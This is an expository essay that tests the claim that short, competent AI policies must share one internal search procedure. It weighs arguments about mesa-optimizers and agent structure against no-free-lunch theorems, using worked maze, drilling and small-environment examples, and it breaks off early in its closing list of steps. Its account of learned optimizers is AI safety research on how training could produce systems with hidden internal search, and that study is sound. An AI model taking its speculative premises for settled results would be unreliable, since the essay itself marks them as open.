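# No-free-lunch objections to the claim that competent general policies must share internal structure

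## What is claimed about general policies, and what a patchwork would look like

A policy is a rule that maps what a system, such as a chess program or a thermostat, has observed so far to its next action. Some AI safety researchers argue that a short policy that does well at many different tasks must handle them all with the same internal machinery, in particular with one general procedure for searching through possible plans. One objection appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learners and search methods perform equally well on average over a suitably complete set of problems. If the objection holds, competence at "many tasks" means little until someone says which tasks and how often each comes up. On a rival view, a competent policy might be a patchwork of many specialised routines and a rule for choosing among them, with little machinery in common.

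### Three ways to solve a thousand mazes

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of mazes. At the start of each run it receives a map with the exit marked, and at every junction it chooses one of two paths. The maze is the robot's environment, the process that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. The task distribution is the set of mazes the robot may face and the probability of each. In this example, there are 1,000 equally likely mazes, each with 50 junctions.

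One policy for this job is a table of turns, which holds one bit for each junction of each maze and uses the map only to recognise which maze it is in. Its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language, is 50 bits per maze, or 50,000 in all, plus the bits needed for recognition. Another policy is a single path-finding routine, which reads the map, spreads outward from the start until it reaches the exit, and traces the route back. Suppose this routine takes 4,000 bits. Its length doesn't depend on the number of mazes, so the table is shorter only when there are fewer than 80, not counting the bits for recognition.

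The path-finder has shared structure in the sense that the policy reuses the same machinery across tasks. This works because the tasks also have shared structure, meaning regularities that hold across all of them. Every maze consists of corridors that meet at junctions, and every map shows them correctly. If someone replaced each maze's map with a different meaningless symbol, the path-finder would be useless, although the table would work as before.

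Now suppose that ten builders made the mazes, and each had habits. One always put the exit on the outer wall, and another built only spirals. A policy could then consist of ten rules of 300 bits each, one per builder, and a 500-bit rule for telling the builders apart. Short rules that work well only in a limited range of situations are called heuristics, and a policy that combines them in this way is a patchwork policy. At 3,500 bits, it is shorter than the path-finder. With forty builders, the heuristics alone would need 12,000 bits, and the path-finder would be much shorter. These figures are invented, but either kind of policy can be the shorter one, so a preference for short policies doesn't tell us which to expect unless we know who built the mazes.

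### The agent structure question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is), asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a summary by a research group that works on the question, says the idea gained popularity when John Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress, which he did in 2022. Wentworth had in mind a selection theorem, a result that proves something about the internal structure of all systems in a broad class that behave in a certain way. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, the topic page on the forum where most of these posts appeared, says that the structure in question usually involves some search procedure.

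Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to state this claim precisely enough to be mathematically proved or refuted. The post reserves the word "agent" for a structure with three parts. A world model starts out uninformed and updates from observations. A planning module finds candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of values is then used to pick the preferred outcome. "Policy" is the neutral term for anything that may or may not have these parts.

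At each time step in the formal setting, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its internal state and emits an action, and the environment updates its state in response. Altair runs every policy in some class in every environment in some class up to a time *t*. It then scores each policy on the resulting environment states and discards those that score below a threshold *p*.

Lookup tables pass this filter. For any policy that performs well, a table could list every possible history of observations next to the action the policy would take. The table would score exactly as well but have no interesting structure. Altair therefore adds a cap *ℓ* on description length. The table needs a row for every history, so its size grows exponentially with time. If each step brings one of two observations, 50 steps require about 10<sup>15</sup> rows. A policy under the cap must produce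 the same behaviour from far fewer bits, and its structure is whatever makes that compression possible. The further claim that this structure must be a search procedure needs separate support.

The hoped-for theorem would supply a function *f*(*t*, *p*, *ℓ*) that gives a lower bound on the amount of agent structure in every surviving policy, on a scale from zero for a lookup table to one for an ideal agent. Ideally the bound would rise towards one as the runs get longer, the threshold stricter and the cap tighter. The cap must still leave room for at least one real agent, because a cap that is too tight excludes every competent policy. Only finitely many scores are possible within a finite time, so a threshold that kept rising would eventually exclude every policy. Altair therefore measures the gap between a policy's score and the ideal score. A more serious problem is that the constant function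 *f* = 0 trivially meets the definition, and the post allows that there may be no better function, because a family of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with zero agent structure. A good enough patchwork might belong to that family.

Much depends on which environments the class includes. Altair wants a diverse class because trivial policies can succeed in a narrow one. If the environments are all mazes without loops, and a policy only has to reach the end eventually, then the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every one of them, though nobody would call that rule an agent. The cap on description length does not rule it out, because the rule is much shorter than any path-finder, and tightening the cap would exclude the path-finders first.

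Filtering for robust policies instead, as Altair suggests, does help. This means enlarging the class of environments until a finite table fails because it has no rows for the new cases. A policy with agent structure may well generalise to them. Adding mazes with loops can also rule out the wall-follower, because in some of them it will circle forever without finding the exit.

But the enlargement has to stop before the set of environments is complete enough for the no-free-lunch theorems to apply, because at that point the path-finder has no advantage over the table. The formalism does not fix where to stop. Expected performance requires a probability for each environment, and as Altair notes, those probabilities can be uniform if the class is finite but not if it is infinite. Altair leans towards weighting environments by something like their description length, provided an agent could reasonably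 have anticipated the weighting. This choice of weighting is the premise about the world that critics of the argument ask for, and the result could depend on it entirely.

This is a research programme and not yet a theorem. Altair says it is not even a conjecture, since most of the objects in it have a type but no definition, and nobody has said how to measure agent structure. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". The 2024 post lists a correspondingly wide range of possible outcomes, from the only optimal policy being the one with agent structure to agent structure being formally undecidable. Dovetail would welcome either answer. If the conjecture is mostly true, one could bound how agent-like a machine-learning system is from its performance alone. If it is false, systems can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents inside, and the group expects such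 systems to be less dangerous.

### Reuse, world models and search

Three claims of very different strength are easily confused here. The weakest is that a competent policy reuses some of its parts, which hardly anyone needs to dispute. The table of turns takes 50,000 bits, so a policy that does the same job in 3,500 must use some of its bits for several mazes. Both the path-finder and the patchwork easily satisfy this claim. Each of the patchwork's ten heuristics covers about a hundred mazes by one builder, but that is far less reuse than a single mechanism for all thousand mazes would involve.

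A stronger claim is that a competent policy contains a world model, meaning information from which one can predict how the environment responds to actions. With their famous good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of it. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Their own theorem shows that if a policy takes goals as inputs and comes close enough to the best achievable success rate on a rich set of multi-step goals, an outsider can approximately reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities just by querying the policy. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability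 and Stochasticity*, extends the result to randomised policies and partially observed environments.

Even a bare table that serves a single goal can carry information about its environment, so carrying such information need imply little about a policy's internal machinery. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, and an observer who at first knows nothing about its dynamics. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward gives the observer exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. With 50 states and two actions, this is 50 bits, the same size as one maze's entry in the table of turns. That is a small part of a complete description of the environment, which takes 4,900 independent probabilities. Harwood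 and colleagues state that their result does not address what form a world model takes, and they treat the whole matter as one component of the agent structure problem.

The strongest claim is that a competent policy uses one general internal search for all its tasks. This search is a procedure that takes a goal, compares possible plans or subproblems, and returns a plan. A policy can contain a world model without such a procedure, so finding a world model in a network does not show that the network searches. Suppose the maze robot stores a number for each combination of junction, exit and destination. The number is how many steps it takes to reach the destination by that exit, followed by the shortest route. The robot acts by choosing the exit with the smallest number for its destination, and it never plans a route. Yet the numbers determine the whole map, because an exit that is one step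 from a destination must lead straight to it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Goldie, Richens and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that agents that learn such values for a sufficiently rich set of rewards implicitly encode a unique and accurate world model. The paper also gives a method for extracting the model, and reports accurate dynamics in agents trained on only a handful of reward functions in small simulated tasks.

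The contrast between search and patchwork is less sharp than the maze example suggests. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, describes a language model as something like a huge table whose entries are small pieces of learned computation only a few layers deep, which would make it a patchwork. Some commenters accepted this picture but disputed what follows from it. One argued that if such circuits can produce reasoning at all, the behaviour of the whole may differ in kind from that of the parts, and that human thought may also rest on janky mechanisms. On that view, a system could be a patchwork within a single step and still carry out a search over a thousand steps, so a claim about internal search has to specify the level it applies to.

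Each of the three claims also depends on the tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that a policy with low average regret (the shortfall from the best achievable success rate) on a family of prediction tasks must track the distinctions those tasks test. No theorem of this type can show that a policy must represent distinctions that no task tests. If every goal ends after one step, the policy does not need an accurate world model. As goals get longer, an observer can recover a more precise model from the policy's choices.

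Reuse requires only that there be more tasks than the policy has room to store one by one, and that the tasks be regular enough for a short policy to succeed. For a world model, the results so far require competence at many multi-step goals that together test how the environment responds in every state. No theorem yet gives a condition that would require a single general search procedure. The maze example suggests that the maze builders might have to be so numerous, or so different from each other, that storing a heuristic for each would take more room than storing a path-finder, while their mazes stay similar enough for one path-finder to solve them all. Whether the tasks that occur in nature or in AI training meet both parts of that condition is an open question.

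## The argument that short general policies reuse one search procedure

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made the best-known case that training can produce policies that contain a search procedure. They call the training process the base optimizer. This is usually gradient descent, which changes a neural network's weights in many small steps that reduce its error. They call the resulting policy a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans for one that scores well on some objective. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a policy is a mesa-optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any search, because only its designer searched for a good design.

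### Why a searcher can be the shorter policy

Some tasks require a very complex policy, but base optimizers are generally biased towards simple ones. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search procedure can satisfy both the task and this bias, because it can be short even when the behaviour it produces is complicated, as with the path-finder in the earlier maze example. It can also work out at run time which features of its environment matter, so it needs less built-in knowledge.

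How much shorter a policy gets by reusing one search procedure depends on the tasks. Chess, Go and shogi have an enormous number of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics works well from all of them. Tic-tac-toe is so small that a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so a search procedure would save nothing. A classifier trained on random noise probably can't benefit from compression, because noise has no regularity to exploit.

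Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a single task can be enough. Suppose a policy is trained only to output a path through one maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of turns takes more bits than a general routine for finding a path through any maze. With the invented figures used earlier (one bit per junction and 4,000 bits for the path-finder), this happens above 4,000 junctions. A base optimizer with a strong enough bias towards short policies might then find a policy that solves all mazes, even though training used only one.

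So variety across tasks is not necessary, since complexity within one task can have the same effect. But the example assumes that the correct route is too irregular to have a short description of its own, and that a short path-finder can still solve the maze. If the route alternated left and right, a rule of a few bits would be shorter than both the list and the path-finder.

### The diversity model

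A second argument concerns how to divide optimization between training and running the policy. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, each of which halves the set of candidates still under consideration. They hypothesise that any guaranteed level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Developers of many current models use far more computation to train them than to run them, so it generally makes sense to do most of the optimization in training and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. However, a heuristic has to work on any instance that comes up, whereas a search at run time can be limited to the current instance.

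Their model supposes that an environment consists of *N* instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has *P* bits to spend. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a searcher that can contribute *x* bits at run time, and divides the rest equally among the instances as tuning. Each instance therefore receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training selects the *x* that makes this sum largest.

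The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses invented values, *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup>. One more bit of search then uses about 2*x* bits of training, or 2*x*/*N* bits of tuning per instance. Adding that bit is worthwhile while *x* is below *N*/2, up to *x* = 100, where the searcher uses the whole budget.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search |
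|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search barely helps with ten instances, but with 200 it doubles the total, and the best policy has no tuned heuristics left. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Natural selection directly tuned the simple policies that plants follow, and had to spread that tuning over a great many situations. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimization themselves, based on the situation they are in.

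The model assumes that the cost *f*(*x*) does not depend on the number of instances. Hubinger and colleagues justify this in a footnote on the grounds that optimization "looks the same regardless of what environment it is applied to". A commenter on their forum version of the same material, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, called the assumption very false. The commenter argued that practical search needs knowledge of the domain, and that many problems that are hard in general become easy once a solver can rely on some special structure. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if no route leads back to where it began, and hard otherwise. The reply conceded that the cost will vary, but said it only has to be "relatively independent" of the environment, provided that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

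The argument depends heavily on this concession. If the cost rose in proportion to *N*, the best *x* would be the same for every *N* feasible in training, and greater diversity would be no reason to build a stronger searcher. A modified version of the model can represent the intermediate case, in which several kinds of task each need their own searcher.

Another commenter doubted that the instances need completely distinct policies. Developers pre-train language models on general text so that they can learn particular tasks from little data. GPT-2, an early example, did well across tasks with a single policy for predicting text. More tasks make such pre-training more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the argument's model predicts. That model applies only if tuning on one instance is useless for the others, yet the same searcher works on all of them. Mazes with unrelated layouts fit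 that description, but it is much less obvious that an office worker's tasks do.

### How search could be both general and efficient

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Some sceptics doubt that policies search internally because listing plans and checking each one is hopelessly slow. Wentworth replies that neither people nor good algorithms search this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't compare hundreds of complete trips. If time is scarce and shops are everywhere, the shopper first finds a gap in the calendar and then picks a shop near where they will be at that time.

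The shopper has found a heuristic by constraint relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints on a problem, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and its length suggests which corridors to explore first. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses heuristics of this kind. Relaxation strengthens the compression argument. Efficient search needs heuristics, and a policy that had to store a separate set for every task would be a patchwork again. With relaxation, the policy can store one short routine that generates them.

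Even stored heuristics may serve many tasks. Wentworth observes that they tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with little free time does well to start with the calendar whether planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for most road trips, whatever the destination. He explains that an environment imposes the same constraints on every goal within it, such as physical laws, human laws and a limited budget. His argument relies on this shared structure in the tasks. If every task had its own constraints, the stock of heuristics would have to grow with the number of tasks.

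His remaining argument, from recursion, needs the least variety. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner looks for routes to places in between, such as San Francisco or Sacramento. Each of these is also a path-finding problem, so a procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve them, while a procedure with Seattle built in as its goal cannot. A retargetable search, which accepts different goals, is therefore useful even to a policy with a single final goal, if that goal breaks down into smaller problems of the same kind.

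Wentworth says that such a search only has to handle a broad range of problems, "ideally in some realistic environment". It need not solve every problem, or even every problem with a short specification, since that would be NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time. This restriction protects the argument from the objection that it promises success everywhere, but it also means that someone has to say what a realistic environment is like.

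### Novel situations

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis gave a reason to expect general search even without a preference for short policies. Agents in the real world often meet circumstances they have never faced, so they cannot have memorised even an approximately correct response. If failure is fatal, selection favours generality directly. Ruthenis added that machine learning developers already do something similar when they avoid repeating training examples. The pressure should be stronger still on agents that must thrive in entirely new environments, which is how he suspects human intelligence arose. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this point and called it very important.

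A table of answers fails in new situations, but heuristics can still work. The wall-follower from the earlier example copes with any number of new mazes as long as they have no loops. Search can also fail in new situations. As a commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* noted, it generalises well only if the policy can tell which options it has, what they will lead to, and how good those results are. New situations therefore favour search only when they break the regularities that the heuristics rely on but preserve those that the policy needs to predict the results of its actions.

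Some tasks are like this. Another commenter there described a game in which the player starts with a random string of characters and, ten times in a row, adds either A or B and replaces the result with its hash, a scrambled string with no recognisable relation to the original. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. A heuristic seems useless here, since the only apparent way to choose well is to compute where the choices lead. The commenter was replying to someone who believed that a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance. That person agreed about the game and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but did not yet know how to define them. Wentworth's argument and this objection to it therefore both need a definition of realistic tasks, which is still missing.

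### Does training select short policies?

The compression argument requires both that a searcher would be short and that training favours short policies. Vendrov (2022) disputed the second assumption in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, published two days before Wentworth's post. He pointed out that description length does not measure running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs and one of the slowest. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size computation, which in his illustration has at most 50 serial steps, so any steps the policy uses for search are unavailable for better heuristics. He allowed that search might still work better in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

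Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Human planning barely counts as search in that sense but clearly does in Wentworth's, so part of their disagreement was about the definition. Wentworth's points about heuristics and recursion moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting procedures like A* inside networks, but he did not change his mind about compression.

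Wentworth expected short policies because a policy that depends on fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary. Such a policy fills a larger volume of parameter space, so training is more likely to land on it. Vendrov replied that a model like GPT-3 should then be shrinkable to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, whereas in practice performance drops sharply after about a halving. He thought networks generalise because of weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero. This selects for a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and a network with small weights need not correspond to a short program.

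Lucius Bushnaq answered that a halving is already a lot. The directions in which the parameters can vary freely also need not align with individual parameters, so it may not be possible to delete parameters one by one. He had some mathematics suggesting that low norm and low complexity might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that a proof of this would be a crux for him.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, later worked out part of the volume argument. He measures the description length of a behaviour by the share of parameter space that produces it to within some tolerance, so a behaviour that fills 1/1,024 of the space has a description length of 10 bits. He applies this to a Bayesian learner, which averages over all parameter settings and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Its total error is at most that of any chosen network, plus the description length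 of that network's behaviour in bits and an allowance for the tolerance. How this measure relates to program length remains open. Bushnaq guesses that behaviours with short descriptions by this measure also have fairly short programs, apart from a fixed number of bits for describing the network's architecture. The converse would be that whatever a short program can do within limited time and memory also has a short description by this measure. He expects this to be false for some architectures and could not prove it for transformers (the usual architecture of language models) that write out intermediate steps. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian averaging because it follows one path through parameter space.

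The closest thing to the proof that Vendrov asked for concerns weight norm directly. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layers again and again for as long as they need, and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step *δ*. Let *K* be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proves that as *K* grows, the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute the function, in units of *δ*<sup>2</sup>, approaches

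*K*/log<sub>2</sub> *K*.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. Each weight's value holds only a few bits, but specifying its position takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits when there are *n* non-zero weights. For a shortest program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000. This result rises with *K*, so for complex functions, minimising the norm comes close to minimising program length.

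This is a strong result in favour of the compression argument, but it describes only the best possible network, not how training proceeds. It also doesn't support the volume argument. Musat finds that if one draws the weights of ever larger networks independently at random, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything. His networks may also run for any length of time, so the result doesn't address Vendrov's point that search takes computation.

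Where computation does count, the pressure may be against search. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. He shows that minimising a certain measure of their parameters, which is not the L2 norm, amounts to finding a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible, up to constants and logarithmic terms. A circuit's size is the number of operations it performs. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when a program's running time far exceeds its length. Search programs often fit this description. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected a penalty on running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers, and speculatively conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

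Direct experiments so far support Vendrov, at least for small networks. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether further optimization would preserve networks that perfectly predicted strings from simple artificial languages. For a language of correctly nested brackets of two types, the initial network took 579 bits to describe. An evolutionary search with a penalty on description length shortened it to 327 bits, with an error on new strings 2 per cent above the theoretical minimum. With a penalty on squared weights instead, the search produced a network of 2,248 bits, with an error 21.3 per cent above the minimum. The gaps in error were much smaller when the search could change the weights but not the architecture. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solution in the three languages on which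 Abudy and colleagues could run it, with or without a standard penalty on weights.

These findings don't contradict Musat's theorem. Abudy and colleagues point out that a numerically small weight can hold a lot of information if it has many digits, and Musat rules this out by fixing the precision. The work since 2022 supports some preference for simple functions, but not yet a preference for short programs regardless of how long they run.

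Even a base optimizer that prefers short policies might not find one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent needs a path of roughly continuous improvement, and that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. Evolution produced humans, who can search, but this is weak evidence that gradient descent will find a searcher. Evolution had to specify the brain indirectly, through a much smaller genome, while gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck.

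### What the argument assumes

The full argument, from many tasks to one search procedure, needs the following premises. The first four are about the task distribution.

1. Doing well requires planning, and no cheap rule does as well, as one does in tic-tac-toe. (Tasks)
2. The tasks are too numerous, or a single task is too long and irregular, for stored answers or separate heuristics to be the shorter solution. (Tasks)
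3. The tasks have enough in common that one search procedure works on all of them, and its cost hardly rises with their number. (Tasks)
4. New situations defeat the heuristics that worked before, but the policy can still predict what its actions will lead to. (Tasks; Ruthenis's argument needs this one, while the compression argument can do without it.)
5. Training prefers the shorter of two policies that perform equally well.
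6. The policy has enough time and memory to search, and could not use them better on heuristics.
7. Gradient descent can reach a searcher through small changes that each improve performance or at least do little harm.

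## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove, and what they take from the argument

Four of the premises just listed describe the tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems show that the argument can't drop these premises by assuming a policy that is good at everything. The mathematician David Wolpert proved one theorem about learning and, with William Macready, another about search. Both matter because a policy that plans has to predict what its actions will do and then search for a good plan.

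### Learning from examples

Suppose mushrooms differ in three features (a red cap, spots and a ring), each present or absent, which makes eight kinds. A learner is told whether each of five kinds is poisonous and has to predict the other three, which can turn out in 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 ways. If every labelling of the eight kinds was equally likely at the start, these eight outcomes are still equally likely, whatever the first five labels were. For any three predictions, the learner gets all three right in one outcome, two right in three outcomes, one right in three outcomes and none right in one outcome, an average of 1.5 right. A learner that looks for patterns in the labels therefore does no better on average than one that ignores them.

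The forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* compares the situation to a table that someone filled in by rolling a die once for each entry. Seeing some entries doesn't help anyone guess the rest.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) scores learners by off-training-set error, which counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training examples. Its result applies to zero-one loss, which is one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, as many target functions favour one as favour the other. This holds even for cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method with the fewest errors on held-out examples, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method with the most.

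Wolpert concluded that a low error on a large training set, even from a learner with a limited range of hypotheses, doesn't make a low off-training-set error likely. This is consistent with the similar-looking guarantees of standard learning theory, because those cover new draws from the same source as the training examples. Such draws can include inputs the learner has already seen, which off-training-set error excludes.

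The choice of loss function also matters. In a working paper on the same result, Wolpert noted that some algorithms do better than others on average under quadratic loss, which squares the size of each error. For example, if a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25, while a guess of 0 has an average loss of 0.5. An algorithm that always guesses 0.5 therefore does better than one that always guesses 0, though it has learned nothing from the examples.

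### Searching for a good option

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered methods that try options one at a time, see the score of each, and use the scores so far to choose the next option. The set of options *X* and the set of possible scores *Y* are both finite, so there are |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|</sup> ways to assign scores to options. Each way is a function *f*, and each function is a search problem. Only new options count as trials, and only the resulting scores count towards performance. The theorem states that for any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of trials *m* and any sequence *s* of *m* scores,

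Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*s* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sums run over all possible functions. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both methods.

A driller has four plots of land, each of which either has oil or doesn't, so there are 16 possible maps. Whichever plot the driller tries first, eight of the maps have oil there. Whichever plot comes next, four of those eight have oil there too, whether or not the first result influenced the choice. After two drillings, each of the four possible records (oil then oil, oil then dry, and so on) comes from exactly four maps. In general, each sequence of *m* scores comes from |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|−*m*</sup> functions from *X* to *Y*, whatever the search method.

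Wolpert and Macready's proof extends this count one trial at a time. Summing over all functions ensures that past scores have no bearing on future ones. Toussaint's optimization lecture *No Free Lunch* (2024) gives a shorter version. If the scores of different options carry no information about each other, the next score has the same distribution whichever untried option a method picks. He calls the theorem "almost trivial" and thinks the hard part is interpreting it.

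Hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring option, is therefore no better on average at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to the worst. Adding random choices to a method doesn't change its average performance either. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the rest.

Two methods can have equal averages and still differ on individual problems. Wolpert and Macready constructed a small case in which one method beats another by two points on some function. The second method never wins by that much, but makes up the difference in smaller wins.

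The theorem also leaves out running time, and it doesn't cover methods that use the problem's structure instead of only testing complete plans. Many practical planners use such methods. Branch and bound, for example, scores the first part of a plan and can then discard every plan that begins that way.

### Which sets of problems give equal averages

The averages can be equal even when the set of problems is far from complete. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a sharper theorem in 2001. As Igel and Toussaint state it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods perform equally over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any member's scores among the options always gives a function that is also in the set.

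Suppose the driller knows that exactly two of the four plots have oil. That leaves six maps, and shuffling any of them gives one of the six, so the set is closed. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that past results are then no guide, because someone who knows how many of the untested options have each score must still regard every arrangement of those scores as equally likely. Igel and Toussaint give (|*X*| + 1)/(*n* + 1) as the average number of trials every method needs to find the first of *n* good options, which is 5/3 for the driller.

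If oil collects in pools, so that the two plots with oil are always next to each other, only three of the six maps remain and the set is no longer closed. The table compares two drilling orders by the average number of drillings needed to strike oil. Its last column covers the three maps on which the two plots with oil are not adjacent.

| Order of drilling | All six maps | Oil plots adjacent | Oil plots apart |
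|---|---|---|---|
| Plot 2, then 3, then either end | 5/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Plot 1, then 4, then either middle plot | 5/3 | 2 | 4/3 |

Knowing either regularity would help, but the two favour opposite methods. A driller who knew only that the oil followed some pattern would have no reason to prefer either order. Wolpert and Macready argue more generally that the existence of structure doesn't justify choosing an algorithm unless somebody knows what the structure is and chooses the algorithm to fit it. They support this with versions of the theorem that average over all probability distributions on problems, where again no method does better than another.

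Sets that are closed under permutation are very rare. Every shuffle of a map has the same number of plots with oil, so a closed set must include either all of the maps with a given number or none of them. Four plots can have zero to four with oil, which gives five groups and 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets, out of 65,535 non-empty sets of maps. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove the general formula for the number of closed sets,

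2<sup>*C*</sup> − 1, where *C* is the number of ways to choose |*X*| items from |*X*| + |*Y*| − 1.

With eight plots there are 511 closed sets, and they make up about 4 × 10<sup>−75</sup> of the total.

Igel and Toussaint also argue that the problems people face in practice don't form closed sets. In most of these problems, some options are neighbours, and neighbours have somewhat similar scores. A set cannot be closed if neighbours' scores always differ by less than the gap between the highest and lowest scores of some function in the set, because one way of shuffling that function's scores would place those two on neighbouring options. A limit on the number of local minima also prevents a set from being closed.

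A later version of the theorem covers functions with unequal probabilities. In this version, all methods perform equally if and only if any two functions with the same scores in a different order are equally probable. A distribution chosen at random meets this condition with probability zero.

Real tasks almost certainly don't satisfy the conditions of the theorems, so it would be a mistake to object to the compression argument on the grounds that they do. But a failure of the conditions guarantees only that some two methods differ on some measure of performance, perhaps only slightly, and doesn't show which is better. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer". Their result is also compatible with Wolpert and Macready's, since nearly every distribution of problems favours some methods over others, but no method is favoured on average over all distributions.

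The theorems assume finite sets, and for a continuous range of options the condition for equal averages may be impossible to meet. Toussaint reports an argument by Auger and Teytaud that no proper probability measure over functions satisfies this condition. He thinks the no-free-lunch result still holds for options that are not close together. Gradient methods rely on an assumption about the problem, namely that the function is smooth, so its slope at one place predicts its values nearby.

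### Sixty-four small environments

The same reasoning applies to policies that act in an environment. The following illustration is not a published result. At each of two steps, a policy chooses action A or B and receives a reward of 0 or 1. The second reward can depend on both actions. An environment is a list of six rewards, two for the possible first actions and four for the possible pairs, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 environments.

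Each of the eight deterministic policies consists of a first action, a second action to take after a reward of 0, and a second action to take after a reward of 1. Half of the environments reward any given first action. Among the environments that then give the same first reward, whether 0 or 1, half reward any given second action. So every policy earns a total reward of 2 in 16 environments, 1 in 32 environments and 0 in 16 environments, for an average of 1.

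The same result holds for longer runs. With ten steps there are 2<sup>2,046</sup> environments, and every policy averages 5. Unlike the search theorem, the example doesn't need a rule against repeated trials. A policy that chooses A twice isn't repeating a trial, because the environment may respond differently to the second A.

If the reward now depends only on the current action, each action either always gives a reward or never does, which leaves four environments. The table shows the total reward in each environment for three policies that start with A.

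| Policy | Neither pays | Only A pays | Only B pays | Both pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat if rewarded, otherwise switch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Always choose A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Switch if rewarded, otherwise repeat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

The sensible rule's losses in the other 60 environments offset its advantage. It averages 59/60 there, while the reverse rule averages 61/60. These losses would not matter if those 60 environments never occurred. But the rule is sensible only because actions keep their value from one step to the next.

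In the four environments, only the rule in the first row and its twin that starts with B average more than 1. If the pass mark is 1.1, any deterministic policy that passes must therefore remember whether its first action was rewarded. This is a simple example of a selection theorem. Over all 64 environments, no pass mark would justify the same conclusion.

The structure is only a little memory, and a one-line rule is enough to use it. A planner that knew the four environments would compare the likely rewards and choose the same actions. Competence here requires memory, but we can't infer from it whether the policy searches.

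### The objection step by step

With the theorems and their conditions in place, the objection to the argument for a shared search procedure runs as follows.

1. If all environments are possible and equally likely, every policy has the same expected score.
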